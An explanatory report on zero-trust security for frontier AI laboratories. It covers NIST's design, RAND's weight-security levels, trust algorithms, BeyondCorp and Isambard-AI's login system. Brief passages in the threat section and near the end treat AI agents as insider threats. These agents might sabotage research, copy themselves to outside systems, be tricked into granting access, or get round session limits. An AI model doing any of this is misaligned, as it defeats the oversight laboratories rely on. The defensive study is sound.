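# Zero-trust architecture in frontier AI research environments

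## What zero trust means and what an AI research environment contains

Zero trust is the computer security principle that a request for access should not be trusted because of where it comes from. The person or program making the request must prove, on current evidence, who or what they are and that they have a right to what they want to access, even if they are inside the organisation's own network. A zero trust architecture is a plan for running an organisation's systems on that principle. NIST, the US standards institute, codified the principle in 2020 for government agencies and ordinary companies. Several bodies have since urged frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to adopt it.

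Those laboratories hold an unusually concentrated target for theft: a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training. According to the report, the thief needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights.

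### The perimeter and its weakness

The older design defends the network at its edge. A firewall filters traffic from the internet, remote staff connect through an encrypted tunnel, and anyone who has signed in can then reach many internal systems with few further checks. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) criticise this design in *Zero Trust Architecture*, the NIST publication that defines zero trust. They argue that an organisation with remote offices, home workers and rented cloud servers no longer has a single edge to defend. They also argue that once attackers get past the edge, nothing hinders lateral movement, which is an intruder's passage from one compromised system to others on the same network.

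RAND's catalogue of past attacks shows how easily an attacker can move from one machine to another. In the Sands Hotel hack, intruders broke into a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior systems engineer's credentials, and used them to compromise the rest of the network. The NotPetya malware pulled passwords out of one machine's memory and tried them on the next, causing an estimated $10 billion or more in damage. The Sands case is probably more instructive for a laboratory, where many of the machines are test machines.

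Objections to relying on a network perimeter are older than the term "zero trust". Rose and colleagues trace them to a US Defense Department strategy called "black core", which shifted attention from the edge of the network to the security of individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised "de-perimeterisation", the idea that location on a network should confer little trust. John Kindervag later coined "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester, and Google built an early version, BeyondCorp, for its own staff. NIST published the first public draft of *Zero Trust Architecture* in September 2019 and the final text in August 2020. It then worked with 24 collaborators on a practice guide with 19 example builds. Neither document is binding on private companies.

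Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for reducing uncertainty in making accurate access decisions for each request, assuming that an attacker is already on the network. Each decision should follow least privilege, giving the subject only the permissions its present task needs. A subject is whoever or whatever requests access (a person, a program, a cluster job or an AI agent, together with its device), and a resource is anything it requests access to. Despite its name, zero trust aims only to reduce uncertainty, which Rose and colleagues acknowledge nobody can eliminate.

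NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207) uses an airport to illustrate an implicit trust zone, an area behind a checkpoint where everything is trusted without a further check. Passengers go through security once, and everyone in the boarding area beyond it, including staff and aircrew, counts as screened. On a computer network, the checkpoint is a policy enforcement point, a gateway that a request must pass through. A policy engine decides whether to let the request through by applying a rule, called the trust algorithm, to the evidence. The gateway cannot control traffic that never passes through it again, so the zone behind it should be made as small as possible by moving gateways closer to the resources.

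### The parts of a research environment

Layouts differ between companies, but most large training clusters share the same parts, which are easiest to understand by following one experiment through the cluster.

A researcher connects from a laptop to a login node, a shared machine that gives users access to the cluster and does little heavy computing itself. There, the researcher submits a request for, say, 64 GPUs for six hours to the job scheduler, a program that queues requests and assigns machines to them. The machines are GPU nodes, servers that each hold several of the processors on which models train. A high-speed network, the interconnect, joins them, because the GPUs in a large job must constantly exchange partial results and sit idle while they wait. All the nodes read from and write to shared storage, which holds the training data and the checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of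 the model's weights, often with the training state, that a job saves as it runs so that a crash does not erase weeks of work.

Other services surround this core. Researchers use notebooks, which are interactive documents in the browser, to run code a few lines at a time, often directly on a GPU node. Nearly every job installs software libraries from package registries, and many of these libraries come from the public internet. An experiment tracker records the settings and results of each run, so it accumulates a fairly complete account of what the laboratory has tried and what worked.

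The newest users of the cluster are AI agents, which are language models with access to tools. They write code, launch jobs and read the results with limited supervision. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force. One of the primary cases it covers is a laboratory close to fully automated research, where models generate and run experiments.

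Few people in an AI research environment need access to everything in it. An engineer on the main training run must write to that run's checkpoints but doesn't need another team's data. A researcher who tests how a model answers questions needs to send it prompts and read the replies, which requires no access to the weights. Someone who studies the model's internal computations needs software that reads the weights, but may not need to be able to copy the file. Thiergart and colleagues list training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and this kind of internal study as the work that requires direct access. Administrators who repair the nodes are harder to restrict, because the privileges they need to repair an ordinary Linux machine also let them read nearly everything on it.

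RAND makes the related point that access rules can protect frontier model weights better than the ideas behind them. The weights run to terabytes, and most people who use them don't need flexible access to the whole file, so a laboratory can put them behind an interface that resists copying. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more people need it for their daily work.

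### The seven tenets in a laboratory

Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets of zero trust as an ideal, and acknowledge that an organisation may not fully implement all of them.

1. *Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.* The experiment tracker and the notebook server would need access rules of their own, just as the checkpoint folder does.
2. *The organisation secures all communication, wherever on the network it takes place.* A GPU node would have to authenticate itself to the storage server and encrypt the traffic even if the two machines stand in the same room.
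3. *Access to each resource comes one session at a time, with the least privilege that the task needs.* A job that evaluates one checkpoint would get permission to read that checkpoint, and signing in to the login node would not open the rest of the store.
4. *Policy is dynamic, and takes in the state of the subject, its software and its device, and possibly its behaviour and surroundings.* The same researcher might open a dataset from a fully updated company laptop and meet a refusal on a machine that has missed its security patches.
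5. *The organisation monitors the integrity and security of everything it owns and everything associated with it.* Somebody would have to know what is running on every node, including the server that a colleague set up last week for a quick trial.
6. *The organisation authenticates and authorises strictly before it allows access, and goes on reassessing trust afterwards.* The laboratory would need a way to cut off a running job when the account behind it starts to behave oddly.
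7. *The organisation collects as much information as it can about its assets, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve security.* Records of sign-ins, job submissions and file reads would have to end up where the security team can compare them.

Some of these are easier to meet than others. The first mostly requires making a list. The second affects the interconnect, where any delay leaves expensive processors idle, and the fifth depends on an inventory that a research group can make obsolete in an afternoon. The worked example in Rose and colleagues' text is an employee whose company laptop connects to a human-resources database, which is quite different from a cluster where hundreds of nodes act together for one person.

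### Two common misreadings

Under the third tenet of zero trust, the system grants access by the session, and the check on the requester may have happened only "sometime recently", not directly before the session began. This is looser than the common slogan "never trust, always verify", which people often take to mean that the system rechecks every action. (The wording is not entirely consistent, since the formal definition speaks of decisions per request.) The sixth tenet adds monitoring throughout the session, with a fresh check when policy calls for one, for example after a set time or when the subject asks for a new resource, modifies one, or does something unusual. Each organisation therefore chooses how often to recheck, and Rose and colleagues expect it to weigh security against availability, usability and cost.

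That choice matters more in a laboratory than in an office because a training job can run for weeks. If the system checks the researcher's credentials only at submission and the job keeps its permissions until it ends, the laboratory could claim to follow the third tenet while a decision made weeks earlier still governs access to the checkpoints. The text is clear, however, that approval for one resource never carries over automatically to another.

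Zero trust also allows roles, although it is sometimes misread as forbidding them. Rose and colleagues list roles among the facts an identity system may record, and they want access policies to start from the organisation's roles and needs. But they say an organisation should assign privileges to each subject individually, and not merely because the subject fits a role. Under that rule, the title "research engineer" may count as evidence that someone needs a particular checkpoint, but it should not by itself give that person access to every checkpoint in the store. Plenty of security advice is less strict. In the most basic of RAND's security levels, for instance, least privilege means the lowest access that a small number of predefined roles allows, such as engineering or IT.

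### Who might misuse access

Zero trust fits best when the attacker is an outsider with a stolen account. RAND describes how an attacker got into Uber in 2022 through spearphishing (deceptive messages tailored to a particular target) and used the same kind of deception to get past an authentication app. At the password manager LastPass, attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although a patch had existed for more than two years. They installed a program that recorded keystrokes and used the employee's password to reach sensitive company material. On a cluster that checks users only at entry, such an intruder is indistinguishable from the researcher who owns the account.

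A dishonest employee can get in without stealing anything, because the account is genuine, the laptop belongs to the company, and the request usually has a plausible purpose. RAND excludes insiders from the threat model for its second security level, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, and includes them at the third. It also notes that measures against insiders reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders. Measures against such outsiders only partly protect against real insiders, because an identity check is unlikely to flag people who are using their own identity.

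The third threat is an AI agent that acts outside its task, either because someone planted hostile instructions in a file it reads or because the model pursues something its operators did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned or compromised models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems, as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against hostile states to protect against much of this threat too, and they leave measures specific to misaligned models to later versions. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) notes that agents often work under a human's credentials, so nobody can prove afterwards whether the person or the agent took an action.

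### Who asks AI developers to adopt it

RAND made an early recommendation, and the most detailed one. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and wrote benchmarks for five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last. Zero trust architecture appears by name in the first four levels. RAND specifies it using the maturity model from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The model grades organisations from "Traditional" to "Optimal".

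| RAND level | Attacker the system should likely stop | Minimum stage in CISA's model |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Traditional |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Initial |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Advanced |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Optimal |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Optimal, since all SL4 controls carry over |

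At SL1 this requires very little, since "Traditional" describes an organisation that has not yet started on zero trust. RAND lists zero trust under the security of the network and of sensitive assets other than the weights. It has separate measures for the weights: few and centralised copies, interfaces that resist copying, and at SL4 a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the store. In this scheme, zero trust keeps an intruder from moving freely through the company's systems, and a laboratory that had only zero trust would still lack most of the protections RAND recommends for weights.

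RAND states that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Their research setting covers work on large trained models, such as fine-tuning, but mostly leaves out research on smaller models, where many new ideas are first tested.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter deals with the most advanced models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, its measures against unauthorised access include zero trust architecture, multi-factor authentication, strong passwords and 802.1x, a standard for authenticating devices that join a network. Nearly every item in that list also appears, in almost the same words, in RAND's benchmarks up to SL3, so the drafters very likely consulted RAND's work.

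The chairs describe the Code as a voluntary tool for meeting obligations under the EU's AI Act, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. Companies still have an incentive to sign because, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, regulators will presume that a company which adheres to the Code complies with the Act. This spares the company some of the work of proving compliance. A developer may decline zero trust but would then have to satisfy the regulator another way.

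In May 2026, NIST was still working out its zero-trust advice for AI systems. Commenters on the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, a guide to managing the security risks of AI, had asked it to apply zero trust more consistently to identity, data security, monitoring and governance. NIST presented three options at a working session: leave the subject for later, write a separate section on it, or add considerations to selected parts of the existing text. It preferred the third. It also asked participants how zero trust would differ for AI agents, and suggested short-lived credentials and narrow privileges as starting points.

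The SL5 standard addresses a harder problem, defending against a determined and capable state. RAND had concluded that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from such an attacker, so Thiergart and colleagues designed a research network with no link to any outside network. Within it, the systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights sit in separate enclaves, behind a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth that should hold even if every other measure fails. The design relies on perimeters within a perimeter, but it also limits trust inside them by requiring the AI processors in an enclave to authenticate one another before they exchange data.

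The enclave rules make researchers' work harder. The draft permits only tested, cryptographically signed code inside an enclave and bans interactive coding environments, including notebooks. Researchers must run quick experiments on the wider network, where unreviewed code may run in confined machines with limited privileges.

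## How an access request is decided

Suppose a researcher on a company laptop wants to inspect part of a checkpoint in the laboratory's shared storage. The policy enforcement point and the policy engine handle the request together with a third component, the policy administrator, which carries out the engine's decision by issuing credentials and opening or closing the connection. Rose and colleagues describe the sequence for an office worker who opens a database, and it carries over to the checkpoint with little change:

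1. A device agent on the laptop picks up the request and forwards it to the policy administrator. (This agent is a small piece of security software and has nothing to do with AI agents.) It forms one half of the enforcement point. The other half is a gateway directly in front of the storage server.
2. The policy administrator passes the request to the policy engine.
3. The policy engine runs its trust algorithm and logs the result.
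4. If the engine approves, the policy administrator sets up a channel between the device agent and the gateway. It may send them a network address, a port and a session key, which is an encryption key for this one connection.
5. The device agent and the gateway connect, and the researcher reads the checkpoint over an encrypted link.
6. The connection closes when the researcher finishes. The policy administrator can close it sooner, for example after a time limit, a failed attempt to sign in again or a security alert.

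If the engine denies the request, the administrator never sets up the channel, and the laptop has nothing to connect to. An intruder who scans the network may not even find the storage server, because it answers only connections the system has set up.

The storage server has to pass checks too. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's practice guide (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), describes a separate process for resources. When a server first comes online, the system authenticates it and checks that its software complies with company policy before connecting it to an enforcement point. The system repeats these checks for as long as the server stays online. Without them, an authenticated researcher could load altered weights from a machine that an intruder controls.

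On a real cluster, most checkpoint reads come from jobs on GPU nodes, and few come from laptops. The same three components can handle these reads, but the subject is a program, so the laboratory has to decide whose permissions it runs with.

KuppingerCole's *A Look at NIST's Zero Trust Architecture*, an analyst firm's commentary, argues that separating the engine from the administrator adds no value and can cause confusion. It favors keeping the single decision point of XACML, an existing open standard for access rules. Rose and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some products combine the two in one service. The distinction is still useful for thinking about attacks, because an intruder who controls only the administrator could open a connection that the engine never approved.

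### The control plane and the data plane

The messages used to decide the request travel on the control plane, which also carries the commands that configure the network. The model checkpoint travels on the data plane with other work traffic. The planes may be separated physically, with different cables and switches, or logically, as two networks sharing the same equipment. Enforcement points must be able to send and receive on both planes, but ordinary machines and resources should have no direct access to the control plane.

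Access decisions travel on a separate network from the data plane to limit what an intruder can do after taking over a GPU node. The node sits on the data plane, so the intruder can send requests to any gateway the node can reach. If decisions travelled on the same network, the intruder could also try to impersonate the policy administrator and order a gateway to open.

The control plane carries a few short messages per decision, while the data plane carries the traffic itself, which can include enormous model checkpoints. Rose and colleagues want all business traffic to pass through at least one enforcement point. A laboratory would therefore have to size its policy engine for the number of requests and its gateways for the volume of data. An undersized gateway slows every job that sends data through it, even when the engine decides instantly.

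The organisation also records traffic on the data plane. Even where it cannot read encrypted contents, it can log the destination, the time and the identity of the device. The policy engine can use these logs when it evaluates the next request.

### The evidence behind a decision

Rose and colleagues group the inputs to the trust algorithm under five headings.

- *The access request* names the resource and describes the software that wants it, including the version of the operating system and its security patches. For the checkpoint, the engine might look up whether the program that will read it is on a list of approved applications.
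- *Subject records* cover who is asking. They hold the privileges the organisation has assigned to the researcher and the results of identity checks at the gateways. Some systems also keep a history of the subject's behaviour.
- *Device records* hold the known state of the laptop, such as its software and patches. The engine compares this with what it can observe at the time of the request, and a mismatch may lead it to restrict or refuse access.
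- *The resource's requirements* are the minimum conditions for access, such as multi-factor authentication or a ban on connections from foreign network addresses. Rose and colleagues want the people responsible for the data to write them together with the people responsible for the work that uses it. In a laboratory that would probably mean the storage team and the team running the training.
- *Threat intelligence* consists of reports about new malware, newly discovered software flaws and suspicious traffic, possibly including traffic from the laptop in question. It is the only one of the five inputs that an outside service is likely to control.

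This short list depends on many supporting systems. An identity system manages the accounts, a certificate service issues credentials to people and programs, and monitoring tools inspect the devices and collect the logs. Borchert and colleagues warn that several of these are complex infrastructures in their own right, although diagrams tend to show them as simple plug-ins. The engine relies on the records they supply, so errors or gaps in those records can lead to wrong decisions.

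### Fixed criteria and scores

Trust algorithms differ in how they combine the evidence. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition listed for the resource. A score-based algorithm gives each source of evidence a value, multiplies it by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold for the resource. If the total falls short, the algorithm refuses the request or reduces the privilege, for instance by allowing someone to read a file but not change it. Read-only access does little to protect a model checkpoint because it prevents people from corrupting the weights but still lets them steal a copy.

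An illustrative example, with numbers that come from no standard or product, shows how the two kinds of rule can disagree. Suppose a laboratory rates four kinds of evidence from 0 to 1 and computes

Score = 0.4 × identity + 0.3 × device + 0.2 × behaviour + 0.1 × circumstances.

The researcher has signed in with a hardware key and is using a fully patched company laptop, so identity and device both get a 1. But over the past day, the same account has opened files from several projects the researcher does not work on, and the request arrives late at night.

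| Evidence | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Device | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Circumstances | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.83 |

If a training dataset has a threshold of 0.6 and the checkpoint has a threshold of 0.9, a researcher with a score between the two can open the dataset but not the checkpoint. A criteria-based rule that requires only a strong login and a managed device would grant access to both.

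The criteria-based rule doesn't account for odd behaviour, so a thief who has the researcher's login and laptop meets both conditions and gets the checkpoint. The laboratory could add a third condition, such as no unusual activity in the past day, but then a single odd hour would lock out an honest researcher, however good the other evidence was.

A different fault of the score is that strong evidence of one kind makes up for weak evidence of another. Perfect identity and device values already contribute 0.7, so with these weights even the most alarming behaviour could not keep the account from the dataset. The account could also reach the dataset from an infected personal laptop with a device value of 0 if everything else looked perfect, because the score would still be 0.7.

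The score can be too strict at the checkpoint. Someone whose circumstances rate 0 can reach 0.9 at most, and the score must exceed the threshold, as Rose and colleagues describe it. An engineer trying to repair a failing run at three in the morning from an unfamiliar hotel could therefore never get in. A score of 0.83 also doesn't show that anything is wrong, since the researcher may just have joined a new project.

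A laboratory can avoid some of this by combining the methods. It could require a strong login and a managed device for everyone, and use a score only to judge behaviour and circumstances. It would still have to choose the weights, or find out what they are if they are part of a vendor's proprietary algorithm. A laboratory that cannot see the weights cannot do the calculation above, and might not discover that its behaviour monitoring never affects who can open the dataset.

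Rose and colleagues expect an initial tuning phase in which misconfigured rules block requests they should allow. They give no typical duration, but say it depends partly on how many wrong decisions the organisation can tolerate.

### Single requests and patterns of requests

Trust algorithms also differ in whether they use history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request on its own. This can be faster, but it can miss an attacker who uses a stolen account to request only what that account's role allows. A contextual algorithm also uses the subject's recent activity, so the policy engine must store some history for every person and program, and the gateways must report what each of them does.

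Rose and colleagues describe a human-resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records in a working day. One day the same account requests more than 100. A singular algorithm would probably approve them all, because the employee's job permits each request, but a contextual algorithm may send an alert. In another of their examples, an accountant who usually works in office hours tries to open the financial system in the middle of the night from an unrecognisable location. The contextual algorithm may require stronger proof of identity before granting access.

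These two distinctions are independent, so a score-based algorithm can be singular. The one in the illustration is contextual because it includes a behaviour term. Rose and colleagues regard a contextual algorithm as the ideal but acknowledge that an organisation's existing infrastructure may not support one. They also warn against repeatedly asking people to prove their identity when their behaviour hasn't changed.

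The example of the 100 records doesn't apply neatly to model weights. A thief in a personnel database usually wants many records, so counting them reveals the theft, but a thief in a checkpoint store may want only one checkpoint. A laboratory would probably have to measure something else, such as the volume of data an account reads or whether the researcher's current project uses that checkpoint. It would also have to accept some false alarms, because researchers change their habits more often than clerks do.

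### Where the gateway stands

Even if the engine makes the right decision, it may not protect the checkpoint if the gateway is in the wrong place. Rose and colleagues describe four ways to arrange the enforcement points, and an organisation may use several at once.

The sequence at the start of this section follows the *device agent and gateway* model, which puts software on every company device and a gateway directly in front of each resource. This model gives the finest control, because each gateway protects a single resource and the agent can report the device's state. It also requires the most preparation, because the organisation needs a reliable device-management programme and each resource must be able to communicate with a gateway. People cannot use personal devices unless they install the agent on them.

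In the *enclave* model, one gateway sits at the edge of a group of resources, such as a data centre. This suits older systems that cannot work with their own gateways, and it is the easiest model to fit around an existing GPU cluster. However, the gateway may be unable to protect each resource individually, and people who pass through it may see resources they have no right to use.

The researcher with a score of 0.83 qualifies for the dataset, which requires 0.6, but not for the checkpoint, which requires 0.9. If both sit behind one gateway at the edge of the cluster, the gateway can only admit the researcher to the cluster or turn them away. Admitting them puts them in the same implicit trust zone as the checkpoint, where no enforcement point applies the higher threshold. The checkpoint's protection then depends on whatever file permissions the storage system has, and those may not account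 for the laptop's condition or the account's recent behaviour. A laboratory can reduce the problem by dividing the cluster into smaller enclaves, perhaps reserving one for its most valuable checkpoints, but each enclave needs another gateway.

The *resource portal* model needs no special software on the user's device. Everyone connects through a single gateway, which may lead to one resource or to a whole enclave. This suits personal devices and work with other organisations, such as outside testers who evaluate a model. But the organisation learns much less about the device. It can inspect the device only when it connects, and may not know what happens to it between visits. The portal is also easy for attackers to find and flood with traffic. Rose and colleagues suggest partial remedies, including ample capacity for the portal and browser isolation, which keeps web activity separate from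 the rest of the user's machine.

With *application sandboxing*, approved programs run in sealed compartments on the device, such as virtual machines or containers, and the enforcement point refuses requests from the device's other programs. This may protect the approved programs even when malware has infected the rest of the device. The organisation has to maintain and secure each compartment, and it may see little of what happens outside them. This model would suit a standard tool for browsing datasets but not a script that a researcher rewrites every ten minutes, because nobody could vet each version before it ran.

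### When the decision system fails

When every connection needs approval, all work depends on the components that grant it. Attackers can block access to these components by flooding them with traffic or diverting the network routes to them. A hosting company can also take them offline by mistake. Unexpectedly heavy use can block work too, because the policy administrator may be unable to reach a busy resource to set up a connection that the policy engine has already approved.

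On a cluster, the effect would depend on which component failed. If a gateway goes down, jobs that read data through it stop at once. If only the policy engine is unreachable, open connections might survive until the next scheduled check. But a training run that needs a new session for each save would stall at its next checkpoint, even though all its GPUs still work.

Rose and colleagues recommend running copies of the system in several locations or placing it in a well-secured cloud service. They admit that this only reduces the risk, because cloud services also have outages. A research network with no outside connections, like the one the SL5 draft proposes, could not use an outside cloud and would have to run its own copies. The laboratory could also set its gateways to let traffic through whenever the engine fails to respond. The laboratory's jobs would keep running, but an intruder could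 get past the checks by disabling the engine.

Anyone who can edit the policy engine's rules can give themselves access to every checkpoint in the store, and the gateways will enforce the new rules as they did the old ones. Rose and colleagues want organisations to log and audit every configuration change, but a later audit cannot recover weights that someone has already copied.

Even without changing these rules, an intruder who reads them can learn which accounts can reach which resources, and so which researcher's password is most worth stealing. Rose and colleagues therefore recommend the strictest access policies for the tool that stores the rules, with access only from designated administrator accounts.

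Software may hold some of those administrative powers. Rose and colleagues noted in 2020 that organisations were already using AI and other automated agents to manage network security, sometimes in place of a human administrator. They considered how such agents should authenticate to be an open issue. An agent might need only a stored key where a person would need multi-factor authentication. An attacker could steal that key or trick the agent into granting unauthorised access.

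### What NIST built to test the design

*Zero Trust Architecture* describes components but doesn't specify which products should perform their functions. To address this, Borchert and colleagues built 19 working versions of the architecture from commercial products. The work took four years, according to the Help Net Security article *19 ways to build zero trust*. NIST published the final version of their guide, SP 1800-35, in June 2025.

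The guide covers "conventional, general-purpose enterprise IT infrastructure", such as laptops, desktops, servers and mobile devices. The test laboratory contained four model companies, a branch office and a simulated coffee shop, with links to commercial cloud services. The first three builds protected only resources on company premises and used the companies' identity-management products as policy engines. The next three also protected cloud resources and added tools for discovering new devices.

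The last 13 introduced more elaborate network controls, in various combinations. Some used microsegmentation, which divides the network into small segments, each behind its own enforcement point. Others used a software-defined perimeter, which reconfigures the network after each access decision, or a cloud service that combines networking and security.

The team tested these builds against a set of scenarios, several of which would suit a checkpoint store. In one, the system is supposed to end a session if the user's laptop falls out of compliance. In another, the system blocks a user's access to the public internet while they have highly sensitive data open. A laboratory could apply the same rule to anyone reading a checkpoint, which would close one obvious route for moving data out of the protected environment.

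Some builds did not do everything the design called for. In two of the first three, the system checked users and their devices before and during each session, but never the machine that hosted the resource. A later build that used products from the security company Zscaler could not compute trust scores because none of the participating vendors offered a compatible scoring product. A laboratory that wants a score-based algorithm therefore has to confirm that its chosen products can exchange the necessary data.

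Larger installations often have several policy engines, and Borchert and colleagues found that these typically do not share information. A laptop may be recorded as missing patches in one engine and its owner as behaving suspiciously in another, and each engine decides access requests without the other's evidence.

In the illustrative example, such a gap would reverse the outcome. If the engine that guards the checkpoint never received the reports of odd behaviour and treated their absence as a clean record, the behaviour value would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the score from 0.83 to 0.95, so the researcher would get the checkpoint. If the engine treated missing reports as a 0, the score would fall to 0.75, and even people whose other values were all 1 would score only 0.8 and lose access.

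Some of these failures may be due more to the project than to zero trust. In the early builds, the team used ready-made connections between products instead of writing its own. A frontier laboratory has many engineers who could write these connections, although they would then have to maintain them.

The guide offers much less help with the cluster itself. Its summary document lists no GPU or compute cluster among the components of all 19 builds. The closest is a build on Amazon's cloud that used a service for running containers, which are isolated packages of software. One test scenario also covers requests between containers, including those managed by Kubernetes, a system for running large numbers of containers across many machines. That scenario covers whether one program may call another, but not how a scheduler should pass a researcher's permissions to every node in a training job.

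## Signing people and devices in to a GPU cluster

NIST's example builds don't include GPU clusters, but two published systems cover most of the route from a researcher's laptop to a login node. Google's BeyondCorp, built for the company's own staff, checks the laptop closely. The sign-in system for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, closely checks the person's identity but, as far as its published documents show, does not check the laptop.

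### Google's device checks

*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) announced that Google was getting rid of its privileged office network and moving its internal applications to the internet. Google's *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive* says that new employees can reach their tools from anywhere as long as they use their company laptop, though it admits this is a slight oversimplification.

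Google therefore has to know the state of every laptop. A second *BeyondCorp* paper (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an inventory that combines more than 15 data sources, such as security scans and asset lists, and takes in about three million changes a day. A program uses the inventory to place each device in a trust tier, and every internal service has a minimum tier. A laptop that lacks some minor patches drops to a middle tier and loses access to some applications. One that lacks a critical patch can reach only the services that would repair it, and a stolen laptop can't reach any services.

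Each computer identifies itself with a certificate, a signed file that matches a secret key stored on the machine. The certificate doesn't grant access by itself. If someone installs it on a second computer, the system detects the duplicate and lowers both machines' tiers. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) reports that Google relies on the tiers so heavily that it ignores the usual lists of revoked certificates. When Google suspects that a key has leaked, it downgrades the device.

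Employees reach internal web services through an access proxy, a gateway that applies broad company rules. The application behind it makes finer decisions, such as whether a user may modify a particular record. A single gateway also lets the security team act quickly. When attackers could exploit a flaw in browser plug-ins, Google wrote one rule that sent every outdated copy of Chrome to a page of update instructions, and enforced it across the company within 30 minutes. In the terms of NIST's later design, which has similar parts, the proxy is an enforcement point and the inventory supplies the device records that the policy engine consults.

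Researchers mostly reach GPU clusters through SSH, an encrypted protocol for typing commands on a distant machine. Cittadini and colleagues found that SSH can check a user's certificate but has no built-in way to check the device. The user's certificate can't also identify the laptop, because SSH certificates are portable by design and people expect to use them on several machines. Google therefore wraps the SSH connection in a second encrypted connection, in which the laptop presents its own certificate. The proxy checks the laptop on the outer connection, and the server checks the person on the inner one.

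All this depends on accurate records, but Osborn and colleagues report typing errors, missing entries and repaired laptops that contain another laptop's parts. They warn that mismatches in a tiny fraction of devices can lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of applications. Services that could not yet follow the new rules received exceptions, each with a named owner and an expiry date. These kept people working but made it harder to explain why the system had refused a particular request.

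### Isambard-AI and its four zones

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs Isambard-AI, a £225 million national facility, in partnership with the hardware companies HPE and NVIDIA. Isambard-AI is part of the AI Research Resource, a group of government-funded machines. According to the official guidance in *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, these machines serve public researchers, academia, and small and medium-sized companies. When the designers described Isambard-AI's sign-in system in 2024, 168 of the planned 5,448 GPUs were running as a first phase.

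BriCS had no old system to work around. It started in late 2023 without a data centre or an operations team, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. But its users work for many different employers. Salmon's (2026) *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* reports that a government-commissioned evaluation counted 414 projects from 43 universities on Isambard-AI and its sister machine at Cambridge. BriCS can't give all these users managed laptops, and it has no personnel records to show when one of them changes jobs.

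The designers divided the system into four zones. Outside users enter through the access zone, and research runs in the computing zone. Administrators run the machine from the management zone, while the security zone gathers logs and monitors the other zones. An intruder who takes over a researcher's session in the computing zone should have no direct route to the tools that configure the cluster. In *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, a set of slides from the Bristol team, Williams and Alam (2024) give the main aims as limiting the "blast radius" of an incident, reducing its impact and keeping a reliable audit trail.

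### One login, step by step

A researcher who wants a command line on Isambard-AI needs an SSH key pair, which consists of a private key that stays on the laptop and a public key that others may see. The current instructions, BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*, together with the team's slides, give the following sequence:

1. The researcher runs Clifton, a small program from BriCS, which opens the project portal in a browser.
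2. The portal passes the researcher to MyAccessID, an identity broker. A broker connects the login systems of many institutions to outside services, so Isambard doesn't need a separate arrangement with each university.
3. The researcher signs in through the identity provider, which is normally their own university's login system. The process includes multi-factor authentication.
4. The portal software, Waldur, checks its list of projects and members. Someone with a valid university login but no project gets no further.
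5. A certificate authority called Conch signs the researcher's public key. The resulting certificate is valid for 12 hours, and Clifton saves it on the laptop.
6. The laptop connects to a jump host, a machine that relays connections from the internet to the inside, and presents the certificate.
7. The connection continues to a login node, where the researcher gets a session for the chosen project.

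The same portal also controls a browser route to notebooks.

On a more traditional cluster, the researcher's public key is stored in a file on the server and works until somebody deletes it. StackHPC, a company that builds research computing systems, points out that a web login alone wouldn't solve this, because the operator would still need some way to install, replace and revoke the keys. On Isambard, a leaver's certificate expires without the operator having to delete anything, and the portal won't authorise another one once the person is off the project list.

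The portal, Conch and the jump host roughly correspond to NIST's policy engine, policy administrator and enforcement point, respectively. The match is weakest at the end of a session, because NIST's policy administrator can close a connection at any time, whereas Conch cannot control the connection after it signs a certificate. If a researcher signs in at 9:00 and their university suspends the account at 9:05, the certificate remains valid until 21:00 unless BriCS staff learn of the suspension and intervene.

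A session can outlast the 12-hour certificate used to open it. The login node ends a session only after 24 hours without input, so a researcher who connects just before the certificate expires and then walks away could leave a session open until almost 36 hours after signing in. Occasional typing could keep it open longer. BriCS addresses this partly by forbidding people to leave sessions running after they disconnect, because such sessions would bypass the 12-hour limit. Its staff may end them without warning. Attempts by AI agents to get round the limit also count as a violation of the access terms. Researchers must submit long work to the scheduler as jobs, which don't stop when the certificate expires.

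### A separate account for each project

Isambard-AI gives researchers a separate Unix account for each project they belong to. Linux uses the account a program runs under to decide which files the program may open. On most shared clusters, a person has one account and joins a group for each project, so any program they run can read the files of all their projects. On Isambard-AI, a malicious software library installed for one project runs under that project's account and shouldn't be able to open files from the researcher's other projects.

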